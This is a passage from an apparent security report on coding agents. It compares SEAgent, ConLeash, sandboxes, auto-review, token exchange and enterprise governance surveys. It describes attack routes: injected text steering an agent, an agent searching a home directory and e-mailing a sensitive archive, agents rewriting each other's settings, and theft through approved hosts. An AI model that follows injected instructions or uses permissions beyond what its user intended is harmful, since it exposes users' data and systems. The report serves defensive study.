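| Original conversations, with SEAgent's memory on | 73.0%, 68.3% | 1.8–2.0 s, 3.1–5.8 s |

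SEAgent's checks can't help an agent choose better tools, so the gains on single requests are probably due to chance, and the loss with two tools may be too. The drop in the last row deserves more attention, because correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74.4 to 50 per cent when SEAgent's memory was on. This memory clears the agent's context after each request and uses a separate model to bring back the parts it needs. Ji and colleagues see "no noticeable degradation" in these results, but most users would notice a drop that large. The policy checks took only a few thousandths of a second.

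SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would let untrusted text influence the actions that the policy protects.

Coding agents would run into this problem constantly, because they read outside documentation and then change code. A company would have to label code changes as low-sensitivity or have the system ask the user instead of denying them. A shell is also hard to label, since the same tool can list a folder or upload it. SEAgent can match patterns in a tool's arguments, but somebody must anticipate the commands. None of the tests involved software development. The researchers left out that part of a benchmark for teams of agents because the agents' connections were too complex.

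### Narrower permissions for MCP tools

Users often grant more access than they mean to. Li, Khabra and colleagues call it "implicit privilege escalation" when an agent uses a valid permission to go beyond the risk its user meant to accept. This can happen when the same permission covers both listing and deleting files, when an agent combines tools that are harmless separately, or when users click "Always Allow" to stop the prompts and so expand the agent's effective access.

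In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to answer a product enquiry and permanently approves its file search tool so it can look up prices. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the whole home directory, compresses a sensitive file and e-mails the archive. Every step has a valid permission, because MCP hosts typically record which tool the user approved but not what it was approved to search.

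ConLeash, the paper's system, sits between the agent and its MCP tools. It describes each call by the source of the data, its destination, its sensitivity and the effects of the call. A new call c falls within an approved boundary b only if it is no broader in any of the four:

source(c) ⊑ source(b)

destination(c) ⊑ destination(b)

sensitivity(c) ⊑ sensitivity(b)

effects(c) ⊆ effects(b)

If the user has approved reading files in a sales folder, ConLeash lets the agent open another price list there without asking. It asks before the agent searches the home directory, because that reaches beyond the approved folder, and before it deletes the price list, because the user approved only reading. ConLeash offers narrower and broader permissions, such as this file only or everything in its folder, and turns the user's answer into a rule for later calls.

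Users can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, for example that files outside the project must never go to external recipients, and later approvals don't override them. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it moves, so compressing a file doesn't remove its label.

A language model still translates each call into the four properties, and a conventional logic program then makes the decision. Li, Khabra and colleagues advertise an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but that covers only the logic program. The translation takes another 4.69 seconds per call, which would add almost eight minutes to a task with 100 calls. Storing translations in advance would reduce the delay.

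ConLeash decided 98.2 per cent of steps correctly across 984 sequences of tool calls, mostly generated by a language model. It was weaker on prohibitions, deciding every step correctly in only 73.9 per cent of the sequences that broke one and involved several MCP servers. For instance, it couldn't enforce a ban on adding external attendees to meetings because its rules couldn't distinguish internal e-mail domains from external ones.

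In a replay of 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval, while ordinary "Always Allow" permissions caught none. The calls were labelled using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours it, and crossing a boundary is not necessarily harmful. Some crossings would matter, such as one in which an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

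Sixteen people then tried ConLeash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent under the usual prompts, and each of ConLeash's lasting permissions applied only within a limited boundary. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. These results show that people will use narrower permissions if the software offers them, but not that they make better decisions when the next prompt appears.

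ConLeash does not cover attacks on the operating system, attacks on its own program or malicious MCP servers, so it would not have stopped the plugin swap that AIR demonstrated, in which the plugin itself was the attacker's code.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see, up from the 93 per cent it reported earlier in the year. When Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Codex's automatic reviewer also approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives.

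In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

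Anthropic published this result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and developers may be more careful with their employer's systems. Still, the decline over a session is what fatigue would produce, and it is a good reason not to rely on dozens of prompts a day.

Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve shell commands in advance. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so switching it on can make these users' set-ups stricter.

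Automatic review reduces interruptions much more than it reduces risk. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review handled the other 720, denying seven and stopping to ask a person about three. In synthetic tests, it caught 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3 per cent of the main kinds of prompt injection. OpenAI warns that auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

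The published scores for these reviewers vary widely because the tests measure different things. When Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through auto mode, it caught only six of the 291 boundary crossings. They acknowledge that it wasn't built to catch these, since it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself and does not track what the user agreed to earlier.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode helped. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time in Codex's full-access mode and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. The delegation attacks in *When Context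 Gets Root* got past both companies' reviewers far more often.

In late October, Anthropic was extending auto mode to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators were to receive an e-mail before auto mode became their default, and they can turn it off for everyone. If they keep it, they can add rules about what the reviewer must never allow, but a model still decides whether a rule applies to an action.

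### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox makes most of these approvals unnecessary, because the operating system blocks forbidden actions regardless of intent. Claude Code and Codex both have one, but their defaults differ. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's computer |
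|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for those commands | Only to hosts that a person, a rule or the reviewer has approved | None |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has a sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover Claude's own file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), and the servers and hooks run with the developer's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost all files on the computer, including those that contain credentials. A company that wants one boundary around all of these has to run Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

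If a sandboxed command fails, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. A rule that approves the command in advance also approves this second attempt, so a developer who has allowed a download program for convenience may also have allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

Codex asks for approval before using a connected tool whose own metadata labels it as destructive. This helps when an agent might misuse a tool that is labeled accurately, but the developer of a malicious tool can leave out the label.

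The two products also protect their own settings better than each other's. Inside a project, Codex blocks writes to its own folder, a general agents folder and the version-control data. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings, several shell and editor files and parts of the version-control data. Neither list includes the other product's project folder, so Kaplan's method of making the agents rewrite each other's settings may still work on a computer that has both. An administrator can add Codex's project folder to Claude Code's list of paths where commands may not write.

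### Rules that only administrators can change

Administrators can make the sandbox compulsory, which takes three settings in Claude Code. The first turns the sandbox on, the second stops the program from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, and the third stops commands from being rerun outside it. Without the second setting, a computer that lacks a required component runs commands without the sandbox. Even with all three, developers can exempt particular commands in their personal settings, though a repository's files can no longer do so.

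OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar system for Codex. An administrator can prohibit full access, forbid particular commands, block the reading of credential files and list the MCP servers that developers may use. Codex checks an MCP server's name and its command or web address. This check keeps out unapproved servers but would not detect changed code behind an approved address.

Companies can deliver these rules from OpenAI's servers, but Codex applies them only on a "best-effort" basis. If the download fails and Codex has no valid stored copy, it starts without the rules. Codex also reads rules from a protected file on the computer, so an administrator should put the most important ones there as well.

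### Replacing a broad credential with a narrow one

A sandboxed agent still needs credentials for useful work, such as opening a pull request. Token exchange limits what those credentials allow. A program presents a broad credential to a token service and requests a new one that works only for a particular system, set of actions and period. The service checks the request against the company's policy before issuing the narrower token. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised a version in 2020 as OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange.

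The imaginary company with the parser bug could leave its 90-day credential with a small program outside the sandbox. When a developer assigns the bug, that program would exchange the credential for the one-hour token and pass only the token to the agent.

The standard lets the service issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so under a careless policy the service could return one as powerful as the original. The exchange also doesn't normally cancel the broad credential, so the narrow token protects nothing if the agent can still read the broad one. The service should decide which tokens to issue based on the task a person assigned, because a deceived agent could otherwise request a new token for each repository it was attacking.

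Claude Code has a related feature that hides a credential without limiting its permissions. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. Neither the command nor its logs contain the real value. But a deceived agent can still use the credential at those hosts with its full permissions, so hiding a credential works best when its permissions are also limited. The feature requires an experimental setting that lets the outside program read encrypted traffic. On Macs, Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead of replacing their contents.

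### Which routes each control closes

The reachability graph below follows the same convention as the one for the Binance theft, but shows a coding agent on a developer's computer.

```
                     Stranger's text
                            |
                           (a)
                            v
                      Coding agent
                            |
        +-------------------+-------------------+
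        |                   |                   |
       (b)                 (c)                 (d)
        v                   v                   v
  Project code        Shell command         MCP tool
        |             |           |             |
       (e)           (f)         (g)           (h)
        v             v           v             v
      Build      Credentials   Outside       Company
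     pipeline         |        server        systems
                      |                         ^
                      +-----------(i)-----------+
```

| Control | Arrow it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Agent to sensitive tools (c, d), after it has read unfiltered text | The same arrows after it has read text labelled trusted |
| ConLeash | Agent to MCP tool (d), for calls beyond what the user approved | Calls within the approval, and malicious MCP servers |
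| Sandbox | Shell command to outside server (g), except approved hosts | MCP tools (d, h), changes to project code (b), and credentials (f) unless someone blocks those files |
| Administrator's list of MCP servers | Agent to unapproved MCP tools (d) | Everything that approved tools can reach (h) |
| Approval by a person or a model | None reliably | Any arrow, if the reviewer makes a mistake |
| Hidden credentials | Shell command to the secret itself (f) | Use of the secret at approved hosts (i) |
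| Token exchange | Credentials to systems the task doesn't need (i) | The one system the token names, until it expires |

None of them removes the arrow from a stranger's text to the agent (a), because a coding agent that reads nothing from outside is of little use.

An attacker can steal data through an approved destination. If a company lets its agent contact GitHub, the agent can also contact repositories that an attacker owns. A sandbox that checks only the host name can't distinguish a legitimate upload from a theft. Limiting the agent's token to the company's own repository would stop uploads to the attacker's repository with that token, but the agent could still use a token that the attacker had planted in text it reads.

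These controls would have helped less on the Binance graph. Engineer B ran the malicious assignment by hand, so a coding agent's sandbox would not have contained it. Token exchange would have shortened the life of Engineer A's deployment token, but that helps little while an attacker controls the computer. Neither control would have limited what the signing service could send from the wallets.

Attack routes through the project's code are the hardest to block from the developer's computer, because the agent's job is to change code. Even an agent in a perfect sandbox can write a harmful change that runs later in the build pipeline, so the company has to block that route in the pipeline.

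## How organisations approve and govern coding agents in practice

Technical controls on access work best when a company knows which agents its staff run and which accounts those agents use. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies have only part of this information. Security vendors sponsored all the main surveys, and none focused solely on coding agents, so they give a rough picture of practice.

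### What the surveys asked and who paid for them

In a survey for the software company Strata Identity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 18 per cent of respondents were "highly confident" that their identity systems could manage agents effectively, and a further 35 per cent were moderately confident. The widely quoted figure that 82 per cent of organisations are not highly confident includes this second group, so it does not mean that 82 per cent had lost control.

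A second figure, that only 17 per cent consistently enforce access controls while agents are running, does not appear in the Alliance's announcement of that survey. Two newer surveys asked related questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of respondents told the Alliance in January 2026 that they applied their access rules to agents "very consistently". *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that 34 per cent of respondents to a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) said they checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

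The Alliance also ran a survey for Token Security, another seller of identity products.

| Survey and sponsor | Respondents and date | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata Identity | 285, September–October 2025 | How confident are you that your identity systems can manage agents? | 18% highly confident |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit | 228, January 2026 | How is an agent's identity represented when it acts? | 43% a shared account, 31% a person's identity |
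| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418, January 2026 | Have you discovered unknown agents in the past year? | 82% yes, 41% more than once |
| EMA for Cequence | 202, reported August 2026 | How do your agents receive access? | 33% only what the task needs |

The sponsors of the three Alliance surveys helped write the questions. Sponsors benefit from alarming answers, while respondents may want their own departments to look competent, so the results could be biased in either direction. Even random samples of these sizes would have a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points.

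The incident figures show that some of these results are weak evidence. In both the Token Security and EMA surveys, 65 per cent of organisations reported trouble with an agent. But Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that no respondent in the Token Security survey described an incident without material harm to the business, while in the EMA survey 29 per cent of organisations suffered measurable harm and 36 per cent had only a near miss. Answers about what a company has in place are more useful than these totals, or than the finding in Baron's survey that 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

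Half of the organisations in Baron's survey used agents that write code or assist developers, and 35 per cent had agents that interacted with build pipelines. FIR Risk Platform's *The Agents Have Keys* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 86 per cent used coding agents and 42 per cent trusted agents to lead development with limited human review. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in showing that adoption is widespread.

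### Approved products with unapproved connections

A company may approve a coding agent that can read one repository. If a developer connects it to the support ticket system through an MCP server a month later, the agent is still the product the company approved, but it can now reach a second system, and strangers can send it text.

In the EMA survey, about 14 per cent of organisations let agents make unrestricted MCP connections. Most of the others limited connections to an approved list, but only 49 per cent of those with a list had a team that regularly maintained and audited it. At most 42 per cent of all the organisations therefore had both a list and a team maintaining it. An unmaintained list can still block unknown servers, but it won't show whether an approved server has since gained new tools.

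Responsibility for these later changes is often unclear. When Baron asked who decides how agents sign in to systems and what they can reach, 28 per cent named the security team, 21 per cent development or engineering, 19 per cent IT and 9 per cent the identity team. Another 9 per cent said there was no clear owner. In the EMA survey, the chief information or technology officer approved deployments at 54.5 per cent of organisations, and the head of security at 15.8 per cent. Either arrangement can work if someone must also approve new connections.

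### Logs that cannot tell an agent from a developer

When a developer's coding agent deletes a branch using the developer's login, the code hosting service records the deletion, the time and the developer's name, just as it would if the developer had typed the command. An investigator would have to check the agent's session record, which may be on the developer's laptop or with the vendor, to tell which of them deleted the branch.

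Baron's respondents could choose more than one answer when asked how their agents identify themselves. The last column shows what a server can record under each arrangement.

| How the agent identifies itself | Respondents | What the server's log can show |
|---|---|---|
| As a human user | 31% | The developer's name, whoever acted |
| Through a shared or generic service account | 43% | The account, but not which agent or person used it |
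| Through an application or workload identity | 52% | The application, but perhaps not which of its agents acted |
| Through its own dedicated identity | 36% | The agent, but not necessarily who gave it the task |

A complete record names both the agent and the person it was working for. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange already has an optional "actor" field that can identify the agent, while the token's subject identifies the developer. If one agent delegates to another, the actor fields can be nested to record the chain. The server must then copy both names into its log.

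Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly tell agents from people, a figure that includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly". In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, but only 25 per cent agreed strongly. The Strata survey found that 28 per cent could reliably trace actions across all their environments. These answers suggest that between a quarter and a third of organisations are sure of their records, and that many others can probably reconstruct events with some effort. In the EMA survey, 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's past 30 days.

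Coding agents are especially prone to this problem because developers like to run them on their own computers. In *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that running agents locally lets them act as the user, makes a central register harder to keep, and encourages people to store permanent credentials in local files. NIST expects local agents to remain in use, and recommends a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container for them.

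### Access that outlasts the review

Ninety-four per cent of EMA's respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 32.7 per cent limited each agent's access to its task. Another 38.1 per cent gave agents broad permanent access and reviewed it periodically, and 7.9 per cent did the same but rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11 per cent gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9 per cent had no consistent process.

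Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence, told SecureWorld that this confidence usually reflects compliance. In his account, staff complete the approval process and assume the result is secure, although nothing may enforce the rules once the agent is running. Cequence sells such enforcement, but Barr's explanation fits the figures. Only 48.5 per cent of respondents were "very confident", so the contrast is slightly weaker than it first appears.

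A periodic review can also miss access that is granted and removed between reviews. If a company reviews permissions every three months, a developer could give an agent a deployment role the day after one review and remove it the day before the next. A role that expires automatically would limit the exposure even if nobody noticed it.

Baron's figures on credentials suggest that many companies don't have this protection. A third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9 per cent said rarely or never. Only 20 per cent replaced them continuously or for each use. Some of those who didn't know may work at companies that handle this well, but a security team can't estimate how useful a stolen credential would be to an attacker without knowing how long it lasts.

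### Agents the company did not know about

In announcing the Token Security survey, the Alliance said that 82 per cent of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" in their environments. Those respondents had reported discovering at least one in the past year. This is partly a good sign, because a company that never searches would report none. But confidence is a poor guide, since 68 per cent of the same respondents reported high confidence in their visibility.

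Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51 per cent), while 40 per cent found them in workflows that developers had created. A list of approved products would miss many of these agents, because a developer can write a short script that connects an approved model to a company database. Network logs and a register of issued credentials are more likely to reveal them.

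Estimates of how many companies have a full inventory of their agents vary with the question asked. In the Strata survey, 21 per cent kept a register of agents updated in real time. In the EMA survey, 47 per cent could not reliably list all their agents, which implies that about half could. Barr advises companies to start with an inventory, then ask whether each agent does what its owners intended and whether it has its own access or inherited someone else's.

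### Whether strict controls drive staff to other tools

Some security specialists argue that heavy controls make this problem worse, because staff who can't get an approved agent quickly will use one that nobody governs. NIST says of consumer services that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their credentials with agents. A commenter on the NIST post from the software company Atsign applied the point to businesses. They argued that people choose insecure arrangements because these are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this. Atsign has a product to promote, but people do have an incentive to choose the fastest arrangement.

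In Baron's survey, 27 per cent of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took four days or more. At four days each, 20 agents would take 80 working days, and nearly 40 per cent of EMA's respondents ran more than 20. A developer with a deadline can avoid that work by letting the agent use the developer's own login.

Other reports also suggest that people work around strict controls. When the NordLayer employee found the Confluence connection blocked, they proposed a new token, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. But none of these surveys compares strict companies with lenient ones, so they cannot show that strictness increases the use of unapproved tools. Reviews had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8 per cent of the organisations EMA surveyed, which may have been the right outcome in many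 cases. Only 2.5 per cent had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns.

The argument is strongest against controls that take up developers' time on every task, such as repeated prompts and long forms, and much weaker against a sandbox or short-lived token that the company sets up once and supplies automatically. A company worried about unapproved tools could therefore offer a preconfigured agent that any developer can start using the same day, and reserve lengthy reviews for requests that would widen the agent's access.

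### Revocation that nobody has tested

Among Baron's respondents, 29 per cent were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35 per cent were moderately confident. About half said they would disable the agent's identity, and the same share said they would revoke its session tokens. Another 21 per cent relied on manual intervention alone, and 7 per cent had no clear way to revoke access.

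These answers describe methods and confidence, not the results of drills. Cline's staff were also confident that they had revoked the right token, but they had revoked the wrong one. In the EMA survey, only 32 per cent of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps.

When an agent uses a borrowed identity, its access is harder to revoke and its actions are harder to identify in the logs. Disabling a developer's account also locks out the developer, and disabling a shared service account also stops other programs that depend on it. Staff may hesitate to do either during an incident, whereas they can disable an agent's own identity without interrupting anyone else. A drill would show in advance whether disabling that identity affects others.

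Organisations also need to govern how agents are retired. Only 21 per cent of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 78 per cent of organisations in a separate survey for Oasis lacked documented, formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. SecureWorld says that organisations had paused or abandoned 30 per cent of pilots, and that most of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. Its figures cover why pilots stopped, but not how many of those credentials still work.

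### What OpenAI and Thoughtworks have published

OpenAI has published its rules for how its own staff use Codex, and has reported that some staff had exempted Python commands from the compulsory sandbox. This shows that practice can drift from a sensible policy even at the company that makes the agent. Other companies can check for the same drift by collecting their developers' permission rules and searching them for broad exemptions.

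After the Cursor breach, the software consultancy Thoughtworks published an article with six measures for AI coding tools. The article presents some of them as the company's usual approach, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the company's position. It is therefore better evidence of what Thoughtworks consultants advise than of what its developers do.

Before adopting a tool, a team should establish why it needs the tool, where the tool comes from, what access it requires and who will maintain it. The team that delivers the software keeps primary responsibility for its tools, even when a central security team has approved them. This leaves the decision largely to people who know how they use the agent, and makes them responsible for any connections added later. But they also want to work quickly, so someone outside the team should control the limits on production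 access.

Thoughtworks recommends a short review period or staged release for updates, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A delay can keep out malicious versions, but without the faster route it would also hold up these fixes. Somebody still has to recognise that an update contains a security fix, and the release notes for Claude Code's plugin fix did not mention it. Thoughtworks also advises companies to prepare to wipe whole workstations and to watch for new SSH keys and startup programs, both of which the tampered Cursor extension tried to add.

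### How far the standards have come

In February 2026, NIST began a programme, run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to support industry standards, open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST's planned guidelines are voluntary and not yet finished, so a supplier can't yet claim to comply with a "NIST agent standard".

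CAISI also asked the public about agent security and summarised the replies in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The summary records opinions and sets no requirements. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists the most common requests, including separate agent identities, limited credentials, monitoring with a way to reverse actions, and a policy layer that always gives the same answer to the same request.

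A second NIST project, on agent identity, is further along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project on 5 February and was open for comment until 2 April. More than 600 responses helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot change.

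NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, which would be more useful to a company than the principles alone. Under an executive order of September 2026, NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so readers may need that term to find these documents. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, and companies can apply those guidelines to agents now.

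The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is also ready to use. OWASP published it in December 2025, and organisations were citing it in their replies to CAISI by March. It lists risk categories, including identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures. A security team can use it to check whether an assessment has missed a type of attack, but it does not certify that a product is safe.

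The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has only a draft. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) last revised their proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, in July. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on identities for software had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change substantially and may never become a standard.

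The July draft from the IETF (2026) explains how to apply or extend existing protocols, such as the OAuth family, rather than proposing a new one, and aims to identify what they lack. Companies can therefore give a coding agent its own identity and a short-lived token for a single system without waiting for the final version. Delegation between agents is less settled. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry details of the original authorisation from one agent to the next so that each could receive less authority than the one before.
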